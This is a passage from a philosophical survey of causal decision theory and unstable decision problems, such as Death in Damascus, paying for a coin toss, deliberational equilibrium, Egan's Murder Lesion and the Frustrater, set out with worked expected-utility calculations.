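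In *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Weirich calls Harper's proposal one of the most elegant but objects that it requires mixed strategies to be freely available. Weirich considers people who cannot randomize, perhaps because the world is deterministic, and people who face a heavy penalty if they do. Suppose Death penalizes coin-tossing, lowering its value by 0.4. On the supposition that the man tosses, the toss is worth 0.1 and either city is worth 0.5, so he has no ratifiable act and Harper's rule gives him no advice.

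Weirich thinks a complete theory should identify a rational choice here. On his rule, an objection to an act doesn't count if following it would lead back to that act. The objection to staying is that going would be better, but going faces the same kind of objection, which leads back to staying. Both cities therefore remain permissible at this stage. Weirich then selects the one that would be worth more if chosen, so the man should stay if he could visit his mother in Damascus.

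Some unstable problems have no ratifiable mixed act even when randomizing carries no penalty. Joyce shows this with a version of the shooting problem in which three people in ten have the lesion that makes them miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Shooting would raise the probability of the lesion to 0.75, and not shooting would lower it to 0.125, so neither act is ratifiable. But using a chance device gives no evidence about the lesion, so its probability stays at 0.3, which makes shooting worth 4 and not shooting 0. A device that gives each an even chance is worth 2, so shooting outright is better. Tossing a fair coin is ratifiable in the Damascus case only because Death's response to a foreseen toss makes the two cities equally good.

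Joyce also points out that people can often ignore the result of a randomizing device. The man's chance of survival rises to 0.5 only if the coin really determines where he goes.

The value of a mixed act is an average of the values of the acts it mixes, so even a perfect coin can at best match the better city's U. This makes it hard to explain why anyone should prefer to randomize. Zollman (2020) concludes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that it is hard to make sense of choosing at random without facing some difficult consequences.

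### Paying for the coin

Arif Ahmed (2014) uses this tie to argue against causal decision theory in "Dicing with Death". In his example, a merchant offers to toss a coin for the man in return for a small fee. Death has foreseen whether the man will accept, but cannot foresee how the coin will land. Lu (2018) sets out Ahmed's argument in *On Dicing with Death*, then defends the theory against it.

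Let c be the fee, measured in the same units as the man's life, and let q be his credence that the entry is Aleppo. Then

U(go to Aleppo) = 1 − q,

U(stay in Damascus) = q,

U(pay for the toss) = 0.5 − c.

The first two values add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and that city beats the toss by at least c. This is true for every value of q, so it is true at every stage of the man's deliberation. According to causal decision theory, then, he should never pay, however small the fee is and however good Death is at predicting him. The toss is also no longer ratifiable, because if we suppose that he pays, going directly to Aleppo is worth 0.5, which is c more than the toss.

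V gives the opposite answer. Each city is worth 0.1 and the toss is worth 0.5 − c, so an evidential decision theorist would pay any fee c below 0.4 for the toss.

Ahmed thinks it is absurd not to pay the merchant. One in ten travellers who choose a city without paying survives, compared with half of those who pay. If the fee is 0.01, a traveller can multiply the chance of survival by five at almost no cost. Ahmed concludes that a theory that never allows paying is false. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, accepts the counterexample and uses it to motivate a rival theory.

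Lu tries to explain away the intuition by comparing two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of penalties watches the kicker's muscles up to the last moment. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. Using it makes sense because it deprives the goalkeeper of information. In the second, the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now only leave a scar, and that Death is like the second goalkeeper because he has already filled in his book.

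The second case is a poor test of the intuition because it is hard to believe that a goalkeeper with his eyes closed would keep his record. Someone who believed he would, and that half of the randomized shots would go in, would have the same reason to use the gadget as Ahmed's traveller has to pay. Lu's example restates the causal verdict without giving Ahmed a new reason to accept it.

### How the indecision ends

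Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, gave a different reply in a 2017 blog post, *Dicing with death*. Ahmed's calculation shows that some city always looks better than the toss, but not that the man can settle on that city, because leaning towards it makes the other look better. The only equilibrium seems to be one in which he is evenly divided between the cities and certain that he will not pay for the toss. The survival rate of one in ten applies to people who settle on a city, which the theory does not let him do.

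Something still has to determine where he spends the next day. Schwarz supposes that an undecided person eventually does one thing or the other by a process that seems random to them, with chances that match their inclinations. Harper held the same view. A man who reasons his way to p = 0.5 "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", and Harper assumed that Death can predict an internal device no better than an external one. If so, the man has no reason to buy the merchant's coin, because his own indecision serves the same purpose.

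The reply therefore depends on what Death can foresee. Schwarz distinguishes four cases. If Death is right nine times in ten about whatever he can foresee, the average payoffs are these:

| Death can foresee | Remain undecided | Pay for the toss | Settle on a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither the coin nor how indecision ends** | 0.5 | 0.5 − c | 0.1 |
| **Only the coin** | 0.5 | 0.1 − c | 0.1 |
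| **Only how indecision ends** | 0.1 | 0.5 − c | 0.1 |
| **Both** | 0.1 | 0.1 − c | 0.1 |

In the first two cases the undecided man does best, and Schwarz counts them against the evidential theory, which tells him to pay in the first and to settle on a city in the second. But Ahmed intended the third case, in which Death can foresee everything except the coin. The original story also supports Ahmed's assumption about indecision, because Death predicts where people will be, however they come to be there. Schwarz's simple reply saves the man by making Death a less reliable predictor. If the man's indecision ended unpredictably, his arrival in Aleppo would not make it 90 per cent likely that the entry was Aleppo, which is the figure the loop began with.

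Lu doubts that the third case is coherent. If Death predicts by simulating the man's reasoning, the simulation will reach p = 0.5 and stop there, so it won't reveal which city he ends up in. But if brains are deterministic and the merchant's coin is not, a predictor who knew enough about the man's brain, and not just his reasons, could foresee which city he would end up in but not how the coin would land. The man could not predict this himself, because he knows only his reasons, and they are evenly balanced.

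Schwarz argues that indecision isn't an equilibrium in the third case, so he doesn't need to deny that case. In Skyrms's model, the value of indecision is the average of the values of the two acts, which is 0.5. But if Death foresees how the indecision will end, the man should expect only a 0.1 probability of surviving. Each city is worth 0.5 to him while he is undecided, so he has a reason to choose one, but as soon as he does, the other looks better. Paying for the toss fails too, because going directly to Aleppo saves the fee. Under causal decision theory, then, no act and no state of indecision is acceptable.

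Schwarz admits that this is awkward but denies that it supports paying for the toss. If the merchant's price were both the man's arms, and the man were confident that he would pay it, he would think Death equally likely to be in either city. Going directly to Aleppo would then give him an even chance of surviving with his arms intact. Ahmed's intuition may come from assuming that one of the three options must be rational and seeing that neither city is. The example shows how tossing can be unstable, but it doesn't make tossing as bad as the alternatives. Schwarz grants that deciding to toss is the best of the unstable states when one compares them by what the man can expect in each.

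The difficulty remains without the coin. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz imagines a Death who is right 60 per cent of the time about people who choose directly and always right about people who remain undecided. Choosing a city gives the man a 40 per cent chance of survival and indecision gives him none. That seems a reason to choose a city, but neither choice is ratifiable, and Schwarz is unsure whether the man should make one. He suggests that every option may be forbidden, that the theory may give no answer, or that there may be no fact about what is permitted. A further rule might rank the unratifiable acts, but Schwarz wonders whether the demand for ratifiability should then also be relaxed in some problems where a ratifiable act exists.

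## Must the man reach equilibrium before he acts?

Suppose there is no merchant and no coin, so the man has only his own thinking to go on. At p = 0.5 the two cities look equally good to him, but he may have to act, or may get tired of thinking, while p is still 0.3. Causal decision theorists disagree about whether he can choose rationally at that point. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a fully rational person would never be at 0.3. Joyce thinks the man should keep thinking as long as he loses nothing by it. Armendt thinks he may act on whatever credences he has.

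### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius starts from a maxim he names after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien": someone who decides rationally should never be in a position to predict regretting the decision. He turns this into a principle called Desire Reflection, on which the desirability of something now should equal the average desirability one expects it to have later:

D_now(X) = E_now[D_later(X)].

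The principle allows someone to prefer bananas today while knowing that they will prefer oranges tomorrow. But it forbids them to want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for that lunch. A trader could charge such a person once to change the order and again to change it back. Arntzenius grants that someone who saw this coming could refuse the first trade, but he still finds the preferences worrying.

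He relies only on a weaker version, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that learning new evidence should not by itself produce a foreseeable change of this kind. If a friend shared your values and initial beliefs, had since learned more, and was allowed to advise you but not to tell you what he knew, you should surely follow his advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position.

Evidential decision theory violates this principle. Arntzenius uses a Newcomb problem with prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor who is right nine times in ten. V is 9 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. But the chooser knows that if she saw inside the boxes, V would be $1 higher for taking both, whatever she saw.

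Causal decision theory satisfies the principle in Damascus. If the man later learns which city he has decided on, U(go) will be 0.1 with probability p and 0.9 with probability 1 − p. The average is

0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p,

which is the value going has for him already. Yet he can still foresee regret, because the drop to 0.1 comes in exactly those cases where he decides to go. Plommer points out that Arntzenius is using the notion of regret in two separate ways. The argument about the well-informed friend supports Weak Desire Reflection, which the man satisfies, so it does not show that he must avoid the regret that follows his own decision. That demand has to stand on the intuitive appeal of Piaf's maxim.

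To meet the demand, Arntzenius proposes "deliberational decision theory", which requires a rational person's credences to be in equilibrium when deliberation ends. He presents the theory as mostly an exposition of Skyrms's work, but he treats the rounds of deliberation as a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. An ideally rational person would never have wrong credences, so they would always be in equilibrium.

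If there are several equilibria, a person could leap straight to one with the highest utility instead of deliberating gradually. With the Nice Demon, that means becoming certain of Act 2, which is then worth 2, however strongly the person was inclined towards Act 1. Schwarz notes in *Back to ratificationism?* that people who leap to the best equilibrium generally do better than those who deliberate gradually. But unlike the gradual changes of belief, the leap does not seem to be driven by evidence.

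### Joyce's requirement of full information

Joyce reaches the same credences without banning regret. According to Armendt, Joyce's requirement of Full Information is that people learn whatever relevant evidence they can get without giving anything up before they decide.

A blackjack player who has looked at only one of his two cards can calculate whether drawing a third would help on average. The calculation is correct given what he knows, but he would be foolish to act on it when he could easily look at his second card first.

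The man at p = 0.3 is in a similar position. His credence that the entry is Aleppo is 0.34, so going is worth 0.66 and staying 0.34. But each further round of thought would give him more free evidence about the book, until p reaches 0.5. Plommer describes the fault at 0.3 as an inconsistency, because the man gives a probability of 0.7 to doing what he now thinks worse, although he takes himself to be someone who does what he thinks best.

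Joyce holds that at equilibrium the man may pick any act that still has positive probability, because all such acts are tied, so he may either ride or stay. In Armendt's reading, Joyce would add that causal decision theory endorsed this all along, even while the man's provisional calculations favoured Aleppo.

Plommer also reports an argument that taking in the free information is better, by the person's initial credences, than either act. That is true of the card player, who can expect to do at least as well by looking. It is doubtful for the man. By his credences at p = 0.3, thinking until he reaches 0.5 and then picking a city at random is worth at most

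0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.5,

while going at once is worth 0.66. The usual proof that free information cannot hurt assumes that a person's present credence equals the average of the credences they expect to have later. A man at 0.3 who foresees that he will end at 0.5 breaks this assumption, since he expects his credence that the entry is Aleppo to rise from 0.34 to 0.5. If he can foresee that, he ought to be at 0.5 already. Joyce's requirement is therefore easier to defend as a rule about respecting evidence than as advice about how to get a better result.

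### Armendt's simpler view

Armendt regards both requirements as additions to causal decision theory, which in his view needs neither. The theory endorses whatever has the highest U by the person's credences at the time, so it endorses going at p = 0.3, staying at p = 0.7 and either at p = 0.5. He does not think these changes discredit the theory, because they are like those of an adviser who updates his advice as relevant news arrives, not one who wavers for no reason.

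In a comment on a blog post by Schwarz, Gallow points out that on this view, if the man is confident that he will go to Aleppo, he is not permitted to go, and the same holds for staying. Schwarz replies that only what is permissible at the time of choice matters. This reply helps when a person will learn something tonight and choose tomorrow, but it helps less in Damascus, where the man becomes confident by making the choice.

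### Stopping at p = 0.3

Suppose the city gates are about to close and p is 0.3. Armendt says the man should go. If the gates had been about to close when p was 0.7, he should have stayed. What he should do depends on when he is interrupted, but so do his beliefs about where Death will be. Armendt supports this by quoting Skyrms, who says that someone who is interrupted and has no special knowledge is no more likely to respond worse than better, and that their present utilities are their best estimate of the final ones.

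Arntzenius's only advice to the man in this situation is that his credences should have been different. Joyce's requirement covers only free information, and once the gates are closing, further thought is no longer free. Armendt expects Joyce to agree that acting before equilibrium can then be rational. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, favours the equilibrium approach on the stated conditions that nothing outside forces a choice and that continuing to deliberate has no drawback.

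The real disagreement between Armendt and Joyce is over a man who has all night to deliberate but stops at 0.3. Armendt holds that, by the man's present credences, going to Aleppo is right and staying is wrong. Joyce holds that the man's calculation is not yet fit to guide a choice, so it gives him no special reason to prefer Aleppo.

The comparison changes if each further round of thinking loses the man 0.02 of utility in sleep. Armendt suggests treating the decision to think further as an option in a larger problem, worth taking only if thinking and then choosing has at least as high an expected utility as acting now. He does not work out a full theory. By the man's credences at 0.3, though, thinking until equilibrium was already worth less than going at once, even without the lost sleep. The extra rounds would not improve his survival rate either, because Death is right nine times in ten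 about travellers who stop at 0.3 and about those who reach 0.5. Arntzenius's ideal person never faces the question of whether to keep thinking, since they do not go through the rounds at all.

### Does foreseeable regret count against an act?

The man feels the regret described in Piaf's maxim before Death arrives. As soon as he has decided on Aleppo and updated his credences, going is worth 0.1 to him and staying 0.9, so he wishes he had decided otherwise. A person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no such regret, because taking both still looks better afterwards.

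Joyce distinguishes regret from warranted regret, and argues that a person can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret. If the man picks Aleppo at p = 0.5, he has no reason at the time to think Damascus better. He gets evidence against Aleppo only when he decides to go there, and deciding to stay would have given him equally strong evidence against Damascus. He can wish he were staying, but this regret is unwarranted because he has no grounds to think he chose badly. His regret would be warranted if he had made the mistake of ignoring free evidence that favoured staying.

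Armendt agrees with Joyce and observes that every pure act in such a problem leads to foreseeable regret. In the Damascus case, the regret is also the same size whichever city the man chooses, a shortfall of 0.8, so it cannot help him decide. Plommer adds that if the person will want to revoke every available decision, rationality cannot require a decision free of regret, since "ought" implies "can". If regret is painful in itself, the pain belongs in the utilities of the outcomes, where it would count against both cities.

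Arntzenius can reply that the man can avoid regret by remaining at p = 0.5. Whether this reply works depends on what a state of indecision is.

### Believing "I am 50 per cent likely to go"

Arntzenius tentatively holds that to make a mixed decision is just to have certain credences about one's acts at the end of a rational deliberation. He rejects the more natural reading, that it is a decision to let chance choose, on grounds like Meacham's: people rarely have a chance device, and having one would change the decision problem. He admits that his view has the odd result that decision theory no longer evaluates acts, only credences about them.

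When deliberation ends with these credences, the man still has to go to Aleppo or stay. A friend can also be 50 per cent sure that he will go, without choosing anything. The man could have the same credence even if a habit he is unaware of made it inevitable that he would stay. So having a credence of 0.5 doesn't make his choice random, although choosing at random would give him a reason to have that credence beforehand.

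Schwarz wants decision theory to connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, as instructions for building an ideal agent would. One could add the rule that a person performs an act once they are certain they will perform it. That would cover ordinary decisions, but not the case of the man in Damascus, who is not certain which act he will perform.

In the blog post *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz contrasts this view with one he had assumed in *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015). On the earlier view, indecision is a distinctive psychological state. The process that ends it seems random, as in his reply to Ahmed, and works below the level of conscious reasons. The man would have full control over whether he was undecided but only probabilistic control over where he went. Schwarz calls this a kind of "reduced agency".

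Ahmed raised a related worry about Arntzenius's theory, asking how someone can be confident of doing one thing while indifferent between that and the alternative. If the journey reduced the value of going by 0.64, for example, the two cities would tie at p = 0.1, and the man would be 90 per cent sure of staying although each city was worth 0.18 to him. Ahmed suspects that such a person has given up their agency. Schwarz answers with the old example of an ass between two equally good stacks of hay. It can resolve to eat from one stack, and be confident that it will, while still finding them equally good. The example shows that confidence and indifference are compatible, but not how the man could come to be 90 per cent confident. The ass's resolution doesn't change the value of the hay, whereas resolving to stay would make Damascus look worse to the man.

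### Could indecision be one of the options?

In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz considered closing the gap by treating decisions, rather than bodily acts, as a person's options. Deciding to go to Aleppo involves hiring a horse, packing and telling one's friends, and it may still not get one there. An evaluation of simply being in Aleppo can leave all this out. If states of decision are options, states of indecision might be too. The man could then choose to be evenly divided between the cities, and that option could be ratifiable, though neither city is. Schwarz found this attractive but was not entirely convinced, partly because someone might punish indecision.

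Gallow argues that the proposal leads to a contradiction. Suppose Death never errs and can foresee how indecision will end, so that indecision is worth 0 whatever the book contains. If indecision is added to the table as a third option, the only equilibrium is one in which the man gives each city a probability of 0.5 and indecision a probability of 0. But a man evenly divided between the cities is undecided. The theory therefore requires him to end up undecided and also forbids him to choose indecision.

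Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but he thinks it can still be the solution to a decision problem if the theory takes its specific drawbacks into account. The contradiction then disappears, because the theory would not recommend indecision to the man if Death can predict where he will go even while he is undecided.

Treating indecision as merely a set of credences does not help either. Schwarz modifies his example of a Death who is right 60 per cent of the time by adding a sister who immediately kills anyone who ends deliberation unsure of what they will do. The man again seems to have good reason to commit to a city, but deliberational decision theory requires him to remain unsure, so the sister would kill him.

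### Plommer's bet on two pets

Plommer's main objection is that Arntzenius miscalculates the value of a mixed decision. He compares the mistake to misvaluing a bet. An animal shelter tosses a fair coin and sends you either two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. A friend now proposes that you bet Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. You would always make one of the two fair bets and always lose. Averaging the values of the separate bets gives zero, which is wrong because Tom's species determines both which bet you make and whether you win it.

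The same thing happens to the man if Death foresees the city he ends up in, and not just his probabilities. Let M be a mixed decision that gives Aleppo a probability of p. On the supposition that he makes it,

U(M | M) = p U(go | go) + (1 − p) U(stay | stay) = 0.1,

U(go | M) = 0.9 − 0.8p,

U(stay | M) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

At p = 0.5, M is worth 0.1 and going directly to either city is worth 0.5. At any other value of p, going directly to one of the cities is worth more than 0.5. So the man would want to revoke every mixed decision, including the one that was supposed to free him from regret.

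The calculation assumes that if he is sure he will make M, his credence that he would survive if he made it equals his credence that he will survive. This result would not follow if the outcome of M were independent of the entry, but Death would then be a less reliable predictor. Plommer accepts that mixed decisions work against a predictor who can foresee only the probabilities, as with Harper's coin.

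The objection applies to only part of Arntzenius's theory. Plommer thinks the theory is right about the credences a rational person has at the end of deliberation, though for Joyce's reasons and not because those credences prevent regret. He also thinks Joyce is right that the man may choose either city, but wrong to allow mixed acts as well.

### Just pick

The practical advice is much the same on all three accounts. Once the man sees that his reasoning leads to a tie, he can pick a city without preferring it. Armendt recommends this as a heuristic, and thinks repeating the reasoning a couple of times is often enough to recognise that it applies. The man then need not calculate the exact equilibrium, which is hard when the payoffs and Death's accuracy are uneven. With more options, he must first discard any that equilibrium rules out, such as paying the merchant for a coin toss.

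Armendt considers a tiebreaker and a mixed act equally good ways to pick, if nothing forbids mixing. But in an uneven problem, the way the man picks can upset the tie. When the journey lowers the value of going by 0.64, staying and going tie at p = 0.1, where p is his probability of going. If he knows he will follow a fair coin, p becomes 0.5, which makes staying worth 0.5 and going worth −0.14. To preserve the tie, he would have to pick in a way that left him 90 per cent confident of staying. In the original story, the options tie at p = 0.5, so a fair coin preserves the tie.

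Carrying out the choice is harder. Plommer observes that a person who notices their hand moving towards one option will become more confident of taking it, and any increase above the equilibrium makes the other option look better. The man must therefore either keep his credence at 0.5 until it is too late to turn back, which is implausible if he is already saddling a camel, or ride on while thinking that he would be safer at home. Plommer leaves this problem unsolved. It is especially awkward for Armendt, whose rule follows present credences and so requires a man who notices in time to turn the camel round.

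## Is indifference right when one mistake is much worse than the other?

In Damascus the man's two possible mistakes are equally bad, so it is easy to accept that he may pick either city. The same advice is harder to accept when one mistake is a disaster and the other only a missed opportunity. Andy Egan described several such choices in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). Ahmed says in *Push the Button* (2012) that many philosophers think these cases justify modifying or dropping causal decision theory.

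### Egan's Murder Lesion

Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Her life will go very well if she hits him, very badly if she misses, and tolerably if she doesn't shoot. She is a good shot, and she doubs she will go through with it. But she knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand at the critical moment, and that most people who shoot have it.

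Joyce's shooting problem, which Ghosh used in her simulations, is this case with exact figures. In Joyce's original payoffs, a hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and refraining 0. Out of 100 people, these are the numbers in each group:

| | Shoot | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Lesion** | 16, who all miss | 4 |
| **No lesion** | 8, who all hit | 72 |

At first, Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, so

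U(shoot) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.

Refraining is worth 0, so causal decision theory tells her to shoot. But 16 of the 24 people who shoot have the lesion, compared with 4 of the 76 who refrain. The probability of the lesion is therefore about 0.667 given that she shoots and 0.053 given that she refrains. If these conditional probabilities stay fixed and s is her probability of shooting,

P(lesion) = 0.053 + 0.614s,

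U(shoot) = 10 − 40 × P(lesion) = 7.9 − 24.6s.

Shooting and refraining have equal expected utility at the equilibrium Ghosh found with the Bayesian rule, where s is about 0.32 and the probability of the lesion is 0.25. Joyce says that once Mary reaches this equilibrium, she may do either.

Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Mary to shoot, and reports that his informants agree. He appeals to the general principle, which Armendt quotes, that it is irrational to choose whichever of two options "you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". If Mary decides to shoot, she should expect to miss.

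Egan's verdict about Mary follows from evidential decision theory, since V is −16.7 for shooting and 0 for refraining. But Egan does not want to adopt that theory, because he thinks causal decision theorists are right to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone who takes both boxes would have been poorer taking only one, whereas two-thirds of the people who shoot would have done better to refrain.

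A causal decision theorist can use the same table to defend shooting. Of the 76 people who refrain, 72 would have hit their target. If all 100 had shot, they would have averaged 2, which is better than if they had all refrained.

### Aversion to loss, or stopping too soon?

Joyce suggests that framing and loss aversion may explain the intuition. People who are averse to loss give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Egan's story presents a miss as a loss and refraining as leaving things as they are. But the −30 already measures how much Mary minds missing, so giving the miss extra weight would count its badness twice.

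Ghosh's version, which adds 30 to every payoff, could be used to test this explanation. The decision problem is the same but no outcome is a loss, so the intuition should weaken if Joyce is right. Armendt allows that Joyce could be right, but points out that Egan emphasises what Mary comes to expect, not how much she dreads it.

Armendt explains the intuition by suggesting that people who share it have deliberated a little and then stopped. Egan's verdict fits Mary's credences just after she notices that she prefers shooting, but causal decision theory gives the same verdict at that point. If she keeps deliberating, she starts to lean towards refraining, which makes shooting look better again. Armendt sees no reason to stop at the first reversal.

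He also thinks Egan misstates the theory by taking it to hold fixed a person's initial views about what her acts would cause, when it uses her current views. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, similarly argues that Egan rejects the theory's verdict under one description of Mary's situation, while the theory reaches that verdict under another, and that the two descriptions are inconsistent with each other.

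These replies explain why neither act looks best for long, but not why people who have followed the reasoning all the way round might still favour refraining. They may be comparing the two decisions Mary could end up making. If she decides to shoot, she should expect to do 16.7 worse than if she had refrained. If she decides to refrain, she should expect to do only 7.9 worse than if she had shot. This comparison doesn't depend on stopping the reasoning at an arbitrary point.

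It doesn't always favour refraining, though. In Joyce's other version of the problem, a miss loses Mary only 10, and the probability of the lesion is 0.75 given shooting and 0.125 given refraining. If she decides to shoot, she can then expect to do 5 worse than by refraining, and if she decides to refrain, 7.5 worse than by shooting. Refraining therefore has the larger shortfall here, so anyone who thinks that only shooting is irrational needs another reason.

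### Choosing what to intend

In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) argues that causal decision theory leads people to refrain in such cases if their options are intentions rather than acts. People can be wrong about which acts they can perform, but on this view they know which decisions they can make.

Bales adapts another of Egan's examples, the Psychopath Button, in which Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button that he thinks only a psychopath would press. In Bales's version, the button deactivates all androids. Lil's credence that she is an android is 0.01, but androids have self-destructive tendencies, and she thinks only an android would be likely to press. Getting rid of the androids is worth 5 to her and dying −100. At first, pressing is worth

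0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4,

so she forms the intention to press. She then becomes 99 per cent sure that she is an android, and the value of pressing falls to −94.

Whether Lil changes her mind depends on when she tends to reconsider her intentions. Bales proposes that rational people reconsider an intention when much more is at stake than when they formed it, and don't reconsider when much less is. For example, a man who resolves while sober not to drive home drunk should not reconsider later to avoid a minor inconvenience. Lil formed her intention to press when only a small gain was at stake. Now her life is at stake, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. After that, only the small gain is at stake again, so she doesn't reconsider.

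If Lil can foresee all this, she has no reason to form the intention to press. She would only have to revise it, which takes effort, so intending to refrain has the higher U from the start.

The answer here depends mostly on the rule about stakes. Bales treats reconsidering as a habit, which causal decision theory does not evaluate, so the theory gives no grounds for objecting when Lil stops thinking at a convenient moment. The rule is also less decisive for Mary. When she forms the intention to shoot, 2 is at stake, and afterwards 16.7, so she should reconsider. When she then decides to refrain, 16.7 is at stake, and afterwards 7.9. It is unclear whether that drop is large enough to keep her from reconsidering again. In the version where a miss costs only 10, the stakes rise from 5 to 7.5 after she decides to refrain, so the rule would not stop her from reconsidering.

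### When nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion

Suppose only one in 500 people without the lesion shoots, and everything else stays the same. The probability of the lesion given shooting rises from 0.667 to 0.99. Mary's initial credence that she has the lesion is still 0.2, so shooting is still worth 2 at first. But if she decides to shoot, she should be almost certain that she will miss, and shooting is then worth −29.6.

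This hardly changes the equilibrium. The payoffs are the same, so the acts still tie when the probability of the lesion is 0.25, which Mary now reaches at s = 0.21 instead of 0.32. Both acts are worth 0 to her at that point, so on Joyce's view she may still shoot.

Joyce's defence of picking was that the man in Damascus would get equally strong evidence against either city by choosing it. Mary's position is asymmetrical, because deciding to shoot leaves her 29.6 short and deciding to refrain leaves her 8.1 short. Joyce can answer that Mary has neither piece of evidence until she decides, so neither can be a reason for deciding one way. But Mary can predict what she would learn from each decision, and she knows which news would be worse.

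Joyce's view that she may pick either act is much easier to accept if she breaks the tie by tossing a coin than if the lesion influences her pick. The coin toss gives her no new evidence about the lesion, so if it comes up for shooting, her chance of hitting is still three in four. But if the lesion also affects which act undecided people pick, picking shooting could be strong evidence that she will miss.

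In a 2008 blog post, Schwarz gave an example with the same imbalance that doesn't involve murder. You and another person each have a button, and the other person will do the same as you. If the other person pushes and you don't, you get €100, but if neither of you pushes, you lose €1,000. Whichever you choose, the other choice would have been better, but not pushing is a much more expensive mistake. Schwarz notes that on some accounts everything you do here is equally rational or irrational, which seems wrong to him.

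### What follows from Egan's principle

In Joyce's original version, Egan's principle rules out refraining as well as shooting, so it leaves Mary with no permissible option. If she decides to refrain, she should be 95 per cent confident that she lacks the lesion and would have hit. She then confidently expects refraining to cause the worse outcome, since it gives her 0 instead of 10.

One way to avoid this is to consider how good or bad the outcomes are, by calculating each act's expected utility with the causal beliefs Mary would have after learning that she had done that act. Fusco proves in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that this gives the same results as evidential decision theory. If Mary shoots, the conditional "if I were to shoot, I would hit" is true exactly when she hits. So, given that she shoots, the conditional has the same probability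 as her hitting, which is one-third. The same reasoning applies to every act and outcome, so the new calculation always yields V.

Someone who follows this rule will refrain from shooting, but will also take only one box in Newcomb's problem, which Egan wanted to avoid. Fusco shows that the same result follows if the conditionals are about the chances an act would produce instead of its definite outcomes. She thinks this result is also awkward for causal decision theorists, because Egan's argument has some force, since people should usually defer to the better-informed beliefs they expect to have later.

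Ahmed defended causal decision theory against Egan in *Push the Button*, two years before he attacked the theory with the merchant's coin. He objected to the intuition itself, arguing that if it is right, then in some other case a person's preferences must violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. He considers such a violation untenable.

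A small change to Mary's problem shows how preferences could go round in a circle. Suppose she can also pay a fee of 1 before shooting, which does nothing for her aim, and that only people without the lesion ever bother to pay. Compare her three options in pairs:

- Shooting for free is better than paying to shoot. It saves her 1 whether or not she has the lesion, just as taking both boxes gains $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box.
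- Paying to shoot is better than refraining. If she pays, she is sure to hit and ends up with 9, and if she refrains, she probably lacks the lesion and would have hit.
- Refraining is better than shooting for free, if Egan's intuition is right.

Neither standard theory has this problem. With Mary's initial credences, U is 2 for shooting, 1 for paying to shoot and 0 for refraining, while V is 9 for paying to shoot, 0 for refraining and −16.7 for shooting. The circle appears only when someone combines the causal verdict in Newcomb's problem with Egan's verdict about Mary. With all three options available, Mary can also see that whichever one she chooses, another would probably have been better.

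Egan's defenders could reply that these pairs are different decision problems, and that a verdict about two options need not hold when there is a third. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed again argues that anyone who accepts causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem should accept it in Egan's cases. Williamson similarly argues in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* that the theory needs no modification.

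### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published a different kind of counterexample in 2019, which Spencer develops in *An argument against causal decision theory*. A person can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has put all $100 in B if he predicted that she would take A, and all of it in A if he predicted B. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he has put $50 in each box. The payoffs in dollars are these:

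| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take A** | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| **Take B** | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| **Take the envelope** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In every column, the payoffs for the two boxes add up to 100. So whatever the person's credences are,

U(A) + U(B) = 100.

At least one box must therefore have an expected value of $50 or more, which is better than the envelope. So causal decision theory does not recommend the envelope at any stage of deliberation. If she deliberates to equilibrium, she is evenly divided between the boxes and certain that she will not take the envelope.

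Suppose the Frustrater predicts each choice correctly nine times in ten and spreads his errors evenly over the other two options. People who take a box then receive $7.50 on average, while people who take the envelope always receive $40. Spencer and Wells think rationality requires taking the envelope.

Unlike Mary's case, this one offers a safe option that, in every state, is worse than one of the risky ones. It resembles Ahmed's case of the merchant's coin, and according to Solomon, Joyce has treated the two as equivalent. But this case doesn't require us to believe in a coin that Death can't foresee, because the safe option is money in an envelope.

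In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer point out that some people want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in this one. Neither standard theory allows that combination, because causal decision theory forbids taking the envelope and evidential decision theory forbids taking both boxes. Some theorists have designed new rules that permit both choices.

### Could it be aversion to risk?

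Solomon (2025) answers that the appeal of the envelope comes from risk aversion. Most people would refuse to bet €100,000 on a coin toss at even odds. Ordinary expected utility theory can explain this, because losing that much money would hurt them more than winning it would help. It is more controversial whether people may be averse to risk even when the payoffs are measured in utility.

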